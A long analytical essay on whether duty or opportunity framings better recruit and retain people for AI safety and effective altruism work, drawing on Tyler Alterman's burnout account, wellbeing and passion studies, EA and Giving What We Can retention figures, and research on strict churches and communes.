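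Nobody appears to have published figures comparing how well obligation and opportunity framings recruit people to AI safety work. Asking AI safety researchers what first persuaded them would help, although they might recall their current reasons instead, and the survey would miss everyone the message had put off. An organisation with a large mailing list could get better evidence by randomly assigning readers different invitations to the same course. If 2 per cent of readers normally applied, it would need about 3,800 people per message for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 3 per cent. 80,000 Hours has had more than 10 million readers on its website, so a trial of this size is feasible.

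Until then, there are individual stories. John Sherman had spent decades in television and video production and "didn't know anything about AI", he told Transformer, when he came across a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk, expected a too-powerful AI to kill every human being. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. Although danger drew him in, he thinks other people need convincing "that they can make a difference" more than they need convincing that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would be bad.

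## Duty, desire and the wellbeing of people who help

Critics of the duty appeal claim that people who join out of duty suffer more guilt and burnout than people who join because the work excites them. A proper test would recruit similar people with each message and follow them for years, and nobody appears to have done this. The available evidence comes mainly from people's accounts of their own distress, along with studies in which psychologists ask people why they help and how they feel.

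### What recruits report

Tyler Alterman helped set up EA Global, the effective altruism conference series, and worked as Director of Growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism's US branch. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (Alterman, 2022), he describes how an argument about duty drew him into the movement and what followed. In 2013 he read Singer's work and then an article that proposed dead children as a unit of currency. The article put the cost of saving a life at about $800, so anyone who spent that much on a laptop had let a child die. Alterman was young and had more time than money, so he applied the argument to his time. He concluded that watching a film made him a murderer, because he could raise $800 in roughly the same number of hours.

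He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, and no number of hours seemed enough. He stopped making art and calling his mother, and gave up his lifelong hope of becoming a father. He also judged other members for cooking elaborate dinners. He asked the article's author for a sequel about time, but the author declined, saying that nobody can do only effective things all the time without going crazy.

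After a couple of years, Alterman began to lose energy. He later became severely depressed, lost the will to live, and spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses. He tried therapy, medication, exercise and much else, but was afraid they might work, because once healthy he would have had to turn himself back into a machine for doing good.

A reader pointed out that Alterman had also had a mysterious gut condition in those years. Alterman replied that his burnout and depression had begun about nine months before it, and that his doctors said such symptoms often follow a period of severe stress. He agreed that the illness had made everything worse. The timing supports his view that the gut condition did not cause the depression, but it does not show that duty did. He had also lost touch with his old friends, and all his new friends were colleagues he did not want to burden.

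The duty Alterman accepted came with an accusation and had no upper limit. Another reader, a man of 42, had pledged a tenth of his income and never thought he should give more. The limit protected him from endless guilt, and he did not describe anything like Alterman's despair. But the pledge was still hard to keep on the minimum wage with a newborn baby, and he wished it made allowance for the cost of basic needs.

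Other readers recognised themselves in the essay, including one who had gone from being quirky and happy to being an eager optimiser, and then a depressed one. She was angry that nobody in the community had noticed how its habits contributed. When she thought of studying anthropology out of interest, people asked her why. They told her that looking after herself was important because it would make her productive, and reassured her that she was a great person because of her impact. Together these remarks suggest that her worth depended on her results, even though none of them states a duty and the last is a compliment.

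Another reader already regarded obligations as a kind of confusion, and thought this was partly why he had not become more deeply involved in effective altruism. He still suffered from panic about threats to human survival. He described it as a belief about how the world is, with no "ought" in it, that left him unable to feel safe even when he was. He thought panic had made him flail, and that calm, steady work would work better than nervous energy even for someone who had to stay up all night to prevent a disaster. AI safety recruiters who avoid talk of duty and lead with the danger could cause this kind of distress.

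The EA Forum entry on the two views of altruism lists other posts on the theme. A 2015 post offers advice on how to adjust "if EA seems overwhelming". Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's post from December 2022 is titled "Things I didn't feel that guilty about before getting involved in effective altruism". "Guilt that doesn't track performance" followed in January 2026 and "EA can feel like an overbearing parent" in February. The complaint has therefore continued beyond the movement's early years.

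Comments in an EA Survey run during the pandemic point to more than one source of distress. About 540 people said what they disliked about the movement, and some named its high standards. An analyst who reread those comments judged that three-quarters were not about how members regard other people. Many respondents said explicitly that members did not look down on them, but that they felt bad because morality seemed to demand so much or because everyone else was so talented. Distress over morality's demands fits the case against duty. Distress over other people's talent comes from comparison, and a recruiter could make it worse by advertising an exciting chance to work with brilliant people.

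This testimony shows that people can suffer badly while trying to meet a duty to help, and it plausibly explains how. It can't show how often this happens, or whether an opportunity message would have been safer. People who burned out and left the movement are less likely to answer its surveys, and people who recognised themselves in Alterman's essay were more likely to comment on it. Alterman believes his experience is common among especially devoted members, but he gives no count.

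Duty would feature in most of these stories even if it did no harm, because most members believe in it. Suppose that 630 of every 1,000 members see helping others as a duty, as in the 2015 survey, and that one in ten burns out whatever they believe. Of the 100 members who burn out, 63 could then blame duty.

### Where duty belongs on a scale of motives

Alterman had understood an obligation as something he would be a bad person for not fulfilling. He eventually asked where his obligation came from. He did not believe a god had commanded it, and society would probably have thought more of him if he had been a management consultant. He concluded that he had been using obligation as a "psychological whip" to make himself do something he already wanted to do.

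Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, has a place for this kind of motive. Pavey, Greitemeyer and Sparks (2012) describe the theory's scale, which runs from controlled motives, such as rewards and punishments, to autonomous ones, such as interest, enjoyment and personal values. Psychologists usually divide the scale into five steps. Take a woman who spends her Saturdays teaching refugees to read. From the most controlled to the most autonomous, her reasons might be:

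1. External pressure: her employer expects staff to volunteer.
2. Internal pressure: she would feel guilty or worthless if she stopped.
3. An endorsed value: she thinks it important that they learn to read, even on mornings when she would rather stay in bed.
4. An integrated value: teaching fits with everything else she cares about and with the kind of person she wants to be.
5. Enjoyment: she loves teaching.

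A sense of duty can belong to any of the first four steps. Alterman's belongs to the second, but the woman at the third step might also say that she has a duty to teach, meaning that she has thought about what her neighbours need and agrees that she ought to help. A night nurse may not enjoy getting up to check on a patient, but she need not feel that her worth is under threat. According to the theory, the harm comes from pressure, so a duty that people endorse should not harm them in the same way.

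Opportunity framing can also produce a controlled motive. A graduate who hears that AI safety is the best chance anyone will ever have to do good may take a job in it because she would despise herself for wasting the chance. Her motive is then at the second step, like Alterman's, even though nobody told her that declining would be wrong.

The theory therefore makes no direct prediction about the two framings. It predicts that recruits will fare better if they come to agree with their reason for helping than if they merely fear the alternative. Singer's classroom method has some merit by this standard, because the students decide for themselves that they should save the child. But it could fail if a student gives money only because he cannot find the flaw in the argument and feels trapped. Grodeck and Schoenegger asked their readers how obligated they felt, but a student who agrees with the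 argument and one who feels trapped by it could both give a high rating.

Alterman changed Singer's pond example to find out what motivation to help would remain without the pressure of duty. He imagined that the universe had declared him good no matter what he did, and asked himself whether he would still want to rescue the child. He answered yes, as did 96 per cent of the 697 people who responded to a similar question in his Twitter poll.

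This suggests that a recruiter can often appeal to a desire people already have. But the poll reached people who follow Alterman, and it asked about one quick rescue. Someone may gladly ruin a pair of shoes for a rescue but feel no desire to give away a tenth of her salary every year, and duty may be her main reason to give. A reader raised the deeper worry that if morality matters only because we care about it, people who care about nobody seem to owe nothing. That is an objection to treating the desire as the whole of morality, but it does not affect Alterman's point that he did not need the threat.

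### Chosen helping and required helping

Psychologists who work with the theory have used diaries and experiments to compare autonomous with controlled helping. In one set of four studies, they asked people each day about their helping and wellbeing, varied whether people had a choice about helping, and had pairs work on a task so that they could also study the recipients. The results supported the view that autonomous helping benefits both the helper and the recipient.

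Diaries and experiments avoid some of the problems with testimony. A diary lets researchers compare the same person's good and bad days, so a lasting tendency to feel guilty cannot explain the difference. An experiment that assigns people to a choice or no-choice condition keeps cheerful and gloomy people from sorting themselves into different conditions.

But telling people that they ought to help leaves them free to refuse. A student has to hand over $3 if the experimenter says so, whereas a reader of Singer can still keep the money. The experiments are good evidence against forcing people to help, for example by making volunteering a condition of membership, but weaker evidence against telling them that they ought to. They also concern small acts over hours or days, while Alterman's decline took years.

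### People who help from pleasure and people who help from duty

Surveys of people's standing motives address the question more directly. *Pleasure and pressure based prosocial motivation* (Gebauer, Riketta and colleagues, 2008) measures pleasure in helping with four statements, such as "Supporting other people makes me very happy", and what it calls pressure with four others. The pressure statements are about feeling obligated or indebted to others and regarding helping as a duty. None of them mentions guilt, punishment or other people's expectations, so "duty" is a more accurate label than "pressure".

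The researchers ran three unpaid online surveys, with 592, 155 and 80 people. The table shows how the two motives related to wellbeing. The life satisfaction figures come from the second survey and the rest from the first. The raw figures are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The adjusted figures show how each motive relates to wellbeing among people who score the same on the other motive. The adjusted figures for positive emotion also control for negative emotion, and vice versa.

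| | Pleasure, raw | Duty, raw | Pleasure, adjusted | Duty, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-actualisation (living by one's own lights) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Self-esteem | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Positive emotion | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Negative emotion | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.23 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.13 |

Gebauer and colleagues base their conclusions on the adjusted figures, in which pleasure in helping was associated with higher wellbeing on every measure. Duty had no clear relationship with most measures, but was modestly associated with more negative emotion. If two people enjoy helping equally, the one whose sense of duty is one standard deviation stronger would score about 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale of feelings such as being upset or ashamed.

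Duty looks better in the raw figures, where people with a stronger sense of duty reported more negative emotion, but also more positive emotion and slightly higher self-esteem. This is because duty and desire tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.58 in the first survey, so a person who feels a strong duty to help usually enjoys helping too.

Whether the adjusted or unadjusted figures matter to a recruiter depends on how a duty message works. If it makes people feel obligated without changing how much they enjoy helping, the adjusted figures are the right ones, and they count somewhat against the message. But a sense of duty may also bring a man to a homeless shelter for his first evening, where he finds that he likes helping. His enjoyment is then a result of his sense of duty, and an analysis that compares him only with people who enjoy helping as much as he does leaves out this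 benefit.

The result for life satisfaction is uncertain. With 155 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted duty figure runs from about −0.29 to 0.03, so the data are compatible with a fairly substantial harm or with none.

Pleasure's advantage may also come partly from the questions, since someone who is cheerful about most things will tend to agree both that helping makes her happy and that her life is going well. Gebauer and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for positive emotion. Pleasure in helping still predicted self-esteem, though the figure fell from 0.27 to 0.15. They acknowledge that the data are correlational and that other traits could explain the pattern. Low wellbeing could also be the cause, if people who are already unhappy come to see helping as another obligation.

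Their first survey includes a small test of how helping feels. The researchers told people that a student who could not afford to pay them was running the study, so taking part was a favour. People who took pleasure in helping enjoyed the survey more (an adjusted figure of 0.26), while a sense of duty made no clear difference (0.07). The test gives no sign that duty makes helping unpleasant, but filling in a questionnaire is a very light duty.

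In all three surveys, both motives predicted how often people said they helped others. But Pavey and colleagues found no positive effect of controlled motivation on helping in three studies. The simplest explanation for the difference is that people often endorse their sense of duty. If duty were only fear of guilt or blame, it should have predicted helping as poorly as controlled motivation did. However, the studies measured helping differently, so this is only a reasonable guess.

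### When passion does the damage

Karnofsky called effective altruism his passion, and recruiters who follow his example hope listeners will come to feel the same. Psychologists distinguish harmonious passion, which a person pursues freely and which leaves room for the rest of life, from obsessive passion. Someone with an obsessive passion also loves the activity but feels driven to pursue it, often because self-respect or other people's acceptance depends on it.

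St-Louis, Carbonneau and Vallerand (2016), in *Passion for a cause*, studied harmonious and obsessive passion among volunteers in local emergencies, community help and humanitarian missions abroad. In their first study of 108 volunteers, those with a more harmonious passion were more satisfied with their work for the cause and had no more injuries from it than others. Those with a more obsessive passion were no more satisfied and had more injuries. A second study of 83 volunteers found the same pattern and identified self-neglect among obsessive volunteers as a likely reason for it.

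The third study followed 77 volunteers through a three-month mission. Harmonious passion predicted a rise in satisfaction and health, while obsessive passion predicted more physical symptoms and worse health. Volunteers who had more obsessive passion before the mission also neglected themselves more and brooded more. St-Louis and colleagues linked the brooding to post-traumatic stress.

Because the third study measured passion before the mission and health afterwards, poor health on the mission cannot have caused the obsession. But obsessive volunteers may have taken on more dangerous tasks, and those tasks, rather than the obsession itself, may have harmed their health. With only 77 people, the study had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.3 or more, so it may have missed modest harms from harmonious passion. Injuries in disaster zones are also weak evidence about people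 who work at computers, though AI safety researchers can neglect themselves and brood too.

*Obsessive passion as an explanation for burnout*, a theoretical article, applies the same idea to humanitarian workers. It argues that workers who lack autonomy develop an obsessive passion, and that this obsession, rather than stressful conditions in themselves, leads to burnout. If that is right, a recruit who loves the work may still burn out.

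Alterman's history fits this account about as well as it fits the case against duty. He describes a progression from wanting to help, to needing to help, to living only to help, so starting from desire did not protect him. Karnofsky, however, set limits on his altruism, so his passion sounds harmonious. A recruiter who conveys Karnofsky's excitement cannot be sure that listeners will also adopt his limits.

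### What an exciting offer can cost

A person who joins because the work is exciting also has to cope when it isn't. Much of AI safety research consists of fixing code, rerunning experiments and reading papers that turn out to be irrelevant. A researcher who thinks of the work as a duty can find a week of this tedious and still think she is doing the right thing. One who has heard that the work is thrilling may wonder what is wrong with her, or conclude that she never really cared. Hennick, the dutiful reader of Karnofsky's essay, had begun to doubt himself in a similar way.

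Employers can also take advantage of enthusiasm. Suppose a small research organisation offers a new recruit low pay and expects her to work at weekends. If everyone has told her how lucky she is to do such fascinating work, she may feel ungrateful for complaining, and her manager may tell himself that she would do it for nothing. A sense of duty exposes her to the same treatment, since she may think that taking holidays would harm the cause. But a manager who presents the work as an opportunity may not notice that he is asking for a sacrifice, which he would have to admit if he appealed to her sense of duty.

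The two attitudes are also hard to separate once someone has the job. A doctor who regards medicine as her calling usually loves the work and also feels bound to do it, and she might give up sleep, money and time with her family for both reasons. A recruiter who gives people a calling may also give them a sense of duty, even if he never mentions duty.

Even pleasure can become a requirement. When Alterman first ran out of energy, he learned that Elon Musk, his model of single-minded work, made time for fun. He went back to films, poems and parties, but only so that he could work again. While watching a film, he felt an urge at the back of his mind for it to refresh him faster. While dancing in Oakland, he wondered how to dance usefully. He ended up feeling worse than when he had denied himself these things, and could not understand why none of his old joys revived him.

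Alterman's readers disagreed about the remedy. One thought he had been essentially right during his worst years, since his own experiences matter no more than anyone else's, and that an altruist should indulge himself only as far as it keeps him effective and committed. Another, who had recovered in a similar way, thought this would not work, because telling a driven person that rest will help him do more good appeals to the part of him that is causing the trouble. This reader thought that to be free of it, such a person has to accept that he might do less good.

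The second reader is more convincing about people in Alterman's condition, since Alterman had tried the first reader's policy and it failed. "Take a holiday, you'll work better afterwards" may be good advice for someone who is merely tired. But a local group gives its members little choice if it recruits them with talk of joy and then justifies every pleasure by its effect on output.

### Who answers a call to duty

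Even if a survey found more burnout among people who joined out of duty, the cause might be a selection effect. Gebauer and colleagues suggest that a feeling of duty might arise from a general feeling of guilt. If so, guilt-prone people may find a duty message more convincing because it matches what they already feel.

In their first survey, people with a stronger sense of duty also cared more about being consistent (adjusted figure 0.23) and had a greater need for structure (0.20). Pleasure in helping was unrelated to either. This suggests that Singer's appeal to consistency should work best on people with a strong sense of duty, who might also find it harder to stop at a tenth of their income when the argument seems to imply that they should give more.

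Selection could have a large effect. Suppose that 30% of guilt-prone recruits burn out and 10% of other recruits do, whichever message they read. If a duty message brings in 60 guilt-prone people and 40 others, 22 burn out. If an opportunity message brings in 30 guilt-prone people and 70 others, 16 burn out. The duty message appears to have caused six extra cases, but the difference comes entirely from who was recruited. Selection could also hide a real harm, for instance if the opportunity message attracted people prone to obsessive passions.

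One way to avoid this problem is to vary the message after people have joined. The organisers of an AI safety course could admit everyone in the same way, then randomly assign half to mentors who describe the work as a responsibility and half to mentors who describe it as an opportunity. They could measure guilt, exhaustion and enjoyment before the course and for a year after it. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Several courses could reach that number by pooling their students. Measuring guilt beforehand would also show whether talk of responsibility harms everyone slightly or a few people severely.

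Until someone runs such a trial, a group leader cannot tell whether changing her message would make her members happier or only attract different members. If duty appeals do attract people who are prone to guilt, she can tell them at the first meeting how much is enough.

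## Duty, desire and how long people stay

Suppose one message persuades 100 people to join a movement, and 30 per cent of them are still active three years later. A second message persuades only 40 people, but 70 per cent of them are still active after the same time. These numbers are invented, and either message could be the one about duty. After three years, the first message has produced 30 active recruits and the second 28. The second would be more effective if more than 75 per cent of its recruits stayed, or if each of those who stayed did a tenth more good than those recruited by the first.

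The ranking also depends on when people become useful. Donors can help from their first month, and over the first three years the popular message supplies about twice as many years of membership. But an AI safety researcher may need two or three years of training before she contributes much, so a recruiter looking for researchers should care more about how many people remain after that. If each group keeps losing members at the same yearly rate as before, the popular message will have 9 active recruits after six years and the other will have about 20. If every newcomer also takes 50 hours of a mentor's time, mentors will spend 5,000 hours on the popular message's recruits to end up with 30 lasting members, compared with 2,000 hours for 28 from the other message.

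### How many people stay in effective altruism

Members of the movement use the term "value drift" for a gradual loss of altruistic commitment. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, Savoie (2018) reported that roughly half of the people he tracked drifted within five years. Most of those he talked to had been very confident they would stay altruistic. Their reasons for drifting varied, but many had started work, moved to a new city, married or had children.

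Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, compared Savoie's figures with five other estimates. Savoie had followed 16 people who gave about half their income or did something equivalent, and 22 who gave about a tenth. Five years later, 9 of the first group and 8 of the second were still doing so. Those who had committed more were more likely to continue, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. About five of the seven who stopped giving half had moved down to a tenth, so they had not left altogether.

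Todd counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped engaging with the community and had stopped working on anything it considers high-impact. By that standard, about 10 of the 69 people at a 2014 retreat had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. He did not try to judge whether people left for good or bad reasons, and some may have been right to leave.

These were mostly people whom Todd's colleagues knew. Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, estimated retention across a much wider group. About 1,500 people took the EA Survey in 2014, but only 885 of those who took it in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that about 60 per cent had stayed. This method misses people who are still involved but have grown tired of surveys. It also counts some who joined by 2014 but never took the 2014 survey. When Wildeford instead matched email addresses, only 15 per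 cent of those who gave one in 2015 gave the same one in 2018, though many had probably changed their address.

| Group | Years | What counted as staying | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People giving about half their income | 5 | Still giving about half | 56% |
| People giving about a tenth | 5 | Still giving about a tenth | 36% |
| Everyone at the 2014 retreat | 6 | Being at least as involved as someone who keeps a giving pledge | 86% |
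| Speakers at the retreat | 6 | The same | 96% |
| EA Survey respondents | 4 | Still taking the survey | about 60% |

Todd thought that friends and colleagues in the movement mattered most for whether someone stayed. He guessed that 10 per cent of enthusiastic, well-connected members would drop out or become less involved within five years, compared with 40 per cent of people who had taken a giving pledge but did little else. In the 2019 EA Survey, 43 per cent of respondents said personal contacts had kept them involved, more than named anything else, which fits his view about friends. If Todd is right, the people a recruit meets in her first year may affect how long she stays more than the message that brought her in does.

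### Who keeps a giving pledge

Giving What We Can has the largest body of records, because people who pledge a tenth of their income can log their donations on its website. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 per cent of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year. He modelled the share who record one t years later as 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52<sup>t</sup> per cent, which is 44 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two and 29 per cent after five. The share hardly falls after that. Those who kept recording donations gave about the same amount each year, roughly $8,500.

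Pledgers don't have to record their donations, so some of the missing 71 per cent may still be giving. Several readers of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, a post that charts these records, said they kept the pledge without reporting it. But people who read posts about pledge records are probably unusually committed. Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023, then followed up a sample of those who didn't reply. Whitfield concluded that, if the follow-up was representative, only about 5 per cent of the non-recorders had given to highly effective charities that year. Among people who had pledged before 2023, 35 per cent recorded a donation and 65 per cent did not, so on that estimate about 38 per cent gave in total.

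The rest had not necessarily abandoned the pledge, since most of those who answered the follow-up intended to give later or said they had no income. But the figures exclude everyone who had formally resigned, so the share of all pledgers, past and present, who still give must be lower.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, though those who stay give more over time. People who began with a Trial Pledge, a smaller or temporary commitment, and later pledged a tenth of their income were much more likely to keep giving than the average pledger.

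A growing movement can still have a retention problem. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that 25 per cent more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. A group of 1,000 people could grow that much by keeping everyone and adding 250, or by losing 500 and adding 750.

### Did duty or excitement bring them in?

None of these studies appears to have compared people by the message that recruited them. The EA Survey asks where people first heard about the movement, but two people who answer "a podcast" may have heard different appeals.

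The year people joined may be a poor proxy for whether they were recruited with a message of duty or opportunity. According to *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, people who pledged from about 2015 onwards stopped reporting donations faster than earlier pledgers. If recruiters had moved from duty to opportunity over those years, this could look like evidence that duty keeps people longer. But *GWWC's giving multiplier*, a separate analysis of the records, finds that earlier pledgers give more, and attributes this to especially zealous people having joined early. Such people might have stayed longer whatever recruiters had said to them.

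Giving What We Can could run a much better test by randomly sending half of its new pledgers regular messages about responsibility and the other half messages about opportunity. It gained about 900 new pledgers in 2024 and roughly 1,100 in 2025. With about 350 people in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share still recording donations. Detecting a rise to 35 per cent would take nearly 1,400 people per group, or about two and a half years of new pledgers. To learn which message recruits people who stay, it would have to vary the pledge page and compare the share of each version's visitors who are active donors several years later.

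### Making people volunteer

Required volunteering at schools and colleges provides some evidence about how pressure relates to later commitment. Stukas, Snyder and Clary (1999), in *The Effects of “Mandatory Volunteerism” on Intentions to Volunteer*, followed students who had to volunteer to graduate. Students with more volunteering experience generally intended to volunteer more in future, but this link disappeared among those who felt strongly controlled from outside.

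Students who resent a requirement may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked students whether it would take outside pressure to get them to volunteer, then required some to serve and gave others a choice. Among students who said they would need pressure, those required to serve were less willing to volunteer again than those given a choice. The requirement made little difference to students who were already inclined to volunteer.

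The researchers persuaded reluctant students in the second group to serve while making sure they still felt free to refuse. A recruiter who calls helping a duty but accepts a refusal is acting more like these researchers than like a college that requires service.

The harm to reluctant students may also matter less in career recruiting. People who don't want to work on AI safety will rarely apply for jobs in it, so most applicants resemble the students whom the requirement barely affected. The exceptions would be people who apply because a partner or close friend expects it.

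Stukas and colleagues measured only what students intended to do. Sparks (2013) describes a study of actual volunteering in Maryland, where every student must complete 75 hours of service before leaving school. The requirement increased volunteering among 8th graders (aged about 13 or 14), mostly in activities that schools organised, but reduced it among older students. Some of the older students may have finished their hours early and felt that they had done their share. A recruiter who tells people exactly how much they are obliged to give similarly risks having them stop once they have given it, but a lifelong pledge to give a tenth of income can't be completed early.

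Other evidence, however, suggests that required service does not put people off volunteering. *A Demonstration That School-Based Required Service Does Not Deter but Heightens Volunteerism* reports that, among 357 students at an urban university, many disliked the idea of forced volunteering, but the great majority of those who had done it for a class supported it afterwards. The requirement did not seem to reduce their intention to volunteer again. Stukas and colleagues also observed that reluctant students could come to enjoy helping if the requirement was gentle and they had some say in what they did.

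A workplace scheme comes closer to moral pressure, because staff may feel pushed even when no rule compels them. In *Perceptions of Pressure to Volunteer in an Employee Volunteering Program May Undermine Future Intentions*, Stukas, Young and Nagpal surveyed about 300 volunteers at a large Australian corporation whose employees could volunteer for one day a year. The "may" in the title is appropriate, because an employee who had a dull day at a charity might later remember having been pressured into it.

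According to self-determination theory, people who begin under pressure can come to value the work. *Volunteer service duration and career adaptability among Chinese university students* found a hint of this. The more pressured students had felt at the start, the more positive the link between their length of service and how well volunteering met their psychological needs, but even among the most pressured, the link was not clearly above zero. *Does Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction Matter to College Students’ Sustained Volunteering?* found that volunteers who felt competent served longer and more often. A newcomer to AI safety who is given a problem she can solve may therefore stay longer than one who spends her first months feeling useless, whichever message brought her in.

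### Wanting to stay in a job and feeling that one ought to

Researchers who study commitment at work distinguish three reasons for staying with an employer. A nurse may stay because she is fond of her hospital (affective commitment), because she feels she owes it loyalty (normative commitment), or because leaving would cost her a pension (continuance commitment). Meyer, Stanley and colleagues (2002), in *Affective, Continuance, and Normative Commitment to the Organization*, combined 155 samples covering about 50,000 employees. The table shows the average correlations, corrected for measurement error. Negative numbers mean that more committed people were less likely to leave or to think about leaving.

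| Reason for staying | Thoughts of leaving | Actually leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| Feeling that one ought to | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| Finding it costly to leave | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Desire is linked much more closely than duty to whether people think about leaving, but both are linked only weakly, and almost equally, to whether they leave. If a fifth of a workforce leaves each year, a correlation of −0.16 means that someone whose sense of obligation is one standard deviation above average has about a 14 per cent chance of leaving, rather than 20 per cent.

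The two motives overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.63, so part of duty's apparent effect could arise because people who feel obliged to stay often also want to. A rough calculation from the averages can separate the two. Among people with the same desire to stay, a sense of obligation has almost no link with thoughts of leaving (0.04) and a small negative link with actually leaving (−0.09). Among people with the same sense of obligation, the figures for desire are −0.58 and −0.11. The small figures are uncertain because the calculation combines averages from different sets of studies. People who feel more obliged to stay may think about quitting as often as colleagues with the same desire to stay, but be slightly less likely to do it.

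That is roughly what an advocate of duty would hope for. Karnofsky's answer about the soup kitchen didn't make clear what would keep altruists working once their passion had gone. A sense of obligation might keep some of them working, without necessarily making them miserable. Meyer and Parfyonova (2010), in *Normative Commitment in the Workplace*, argue that people experience obligation differently depending on what else ties them to the organisation. It feels like a moral duty they are glad to carry out if they also want to be there, but like a debt if they stay mainly because they would lose too much by leaving.

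These results only partly apply to effective altruism. The employees felt obliged to an employer, whereas an AI safety researcher may feel obliged to the people AI could harm. Her sense of duty could lead her to leave a company she thinks is making the danger worse. This would count as turnover in a study of commitment at work, even though she had stayed loyal to her cause. Employees may also develop a sense of obligation over years of good treatment, which a recruiter cannot reproduce with a sentence about what people ought to do.

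### Why strict churches might be strong

Ngo worried that effective altruism might ask too little of people to give them a sense of purpose. The economist Laurence Iannaccone had made a more precise argument about religion in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). It starts from the fact that members of a congregation produce much of what they enjoy about it. Hymns sound better when everyone sings, and a sick member needs others to bring meals. People who rarely attend and contribute little still enjoy some of these benefits, and they make the church less rewarding for everyone else.

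A church cannot easily see who is half-hearted, but it can impose rules that only committed people will accept, such as plain dress or a ban on alcohol. People who want only an occasional pleasant service will go elsewhere. The rules may also lead those who remain to take part more, since someone forbidden to drink or dance has fewer attractive ways to spend Saturday night and may go to a church supper instead. Iannaccone pointed out that members of stricter American denominations attended more often and gave more money, despite having lower incomes on average. He also thought a church could become so strict that it drove away people who would have been good members.

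Strictness can raise the average hours a church's members give while lowering the total. Suppose that 60 members each give five hours a week and 40 give one hour, for a total of 340 hours and an average of 3.4. If a new rule drives out the 40, the average rises to five hours, but the total falls to 300. The total recovers only if the church's more rewarding atmosphere leads the remaining members to give another 40 hours between them or attracts committed newcomers.

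Losing half-hearted people does more harm to effective altruism than to a church. Most of the benefits Iannaccone describes go to the members, who may be happier in a smaller and keener congregation. The benefits of malaria nets go to people outside the movement, and a net works equally well if the donor gives only 1 per cent of their income and never attends a meeting. Iannaccone's argument applies better to a small AI safety research team, where one colleague who has lost interest can delay the whole team's work.

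Strictness also differs from an obligation framing. A group is strict if it asks a lot of its members, whether or not it calls this a duty. If Iannaccone's argument is right, it supports asking more of members, but not telling outsiders that it is wrong to stay away.

### Communes with and without religion

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. They studied 83 communes from 19th-century America, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted the sacrifices each required, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property, living in celibacy and limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of sacrifices had no clear relationship with survival. Religious communes also tended to outlast secular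 ones, even after accounting for the number of sacrifices.

One explanation is that religious believers don't need to ask whether a rule is worth following. A man who believes that God forbids tobacco need not see any earthly benefit from giving it up. A member of a secular commune may ask what the rule is for and leave if the answer doesn't satisfy him. Effective altruism encourages this kind of question, and MacAskill calls the pledge's figure of a tenth arbitrary.

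The study is only weak evidence that demands fail in secular groups. With 53 communes, it was likely to detect only correlations of nearly 0.4 or more, so it could have missed a smaller but useful effect. The result for religious communes could also arise because communes that survive for decades have more time to add rules. The data show how long each commune lasted, not how long its members stayed. A commune that lost half its members every few years but replaced them would still count as long-lived.

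Other movements offer only rough comparisons. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's guess that 20 per cent of the movement's 2,000 most engaged members leave within five years with figures for other groups. The five-year dropout rate was 54 per cent for highly involved members of a Southern Baptist megachurch's youth ministry, 14 to 26 per cent for vegetarians, and 15 to 51 per cent for people who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. The megachurch figure seems to be weak evidence against Iannaccone, even though Southern Baptists are among the stricter American denominations. Many of those young people had presumably joined because their parents did, and leaving home would have tested their commitment however strict the church was.

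### Testing commitment without demanding everything

The Trial Pledge may do some of what Iannaccone thought strict rules do, while asking for much less. Only about 10% of people who take one have gone on to pledge 10% of their income. They already know what regular giving is like, and people who disliked it have had an easy way to stop, so the better retention of those who continue could be a selection effect. The trial might also help people form a habit. Giving What We Can could separate these effects by offering a trial to a random half of the people who are ready to take the full pledge, then comparing everyone in both halves, including those who stop after the trial.

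The months of unpaid preparation before a first job in AI safety already serve as something like a trial. They probably discourage many people who were only briefly excited, but they also discourage people who cannot afford to work without pay. A difficult requirement identifies committed people only if they can meet it more easily than half-hearted people can. Three months of unpaid research is easier for a graduate with rich parents than for a committed nurse with two children, so a group that wants people who will stay might do better to pay recruits during the trial and use the work itself as the test.
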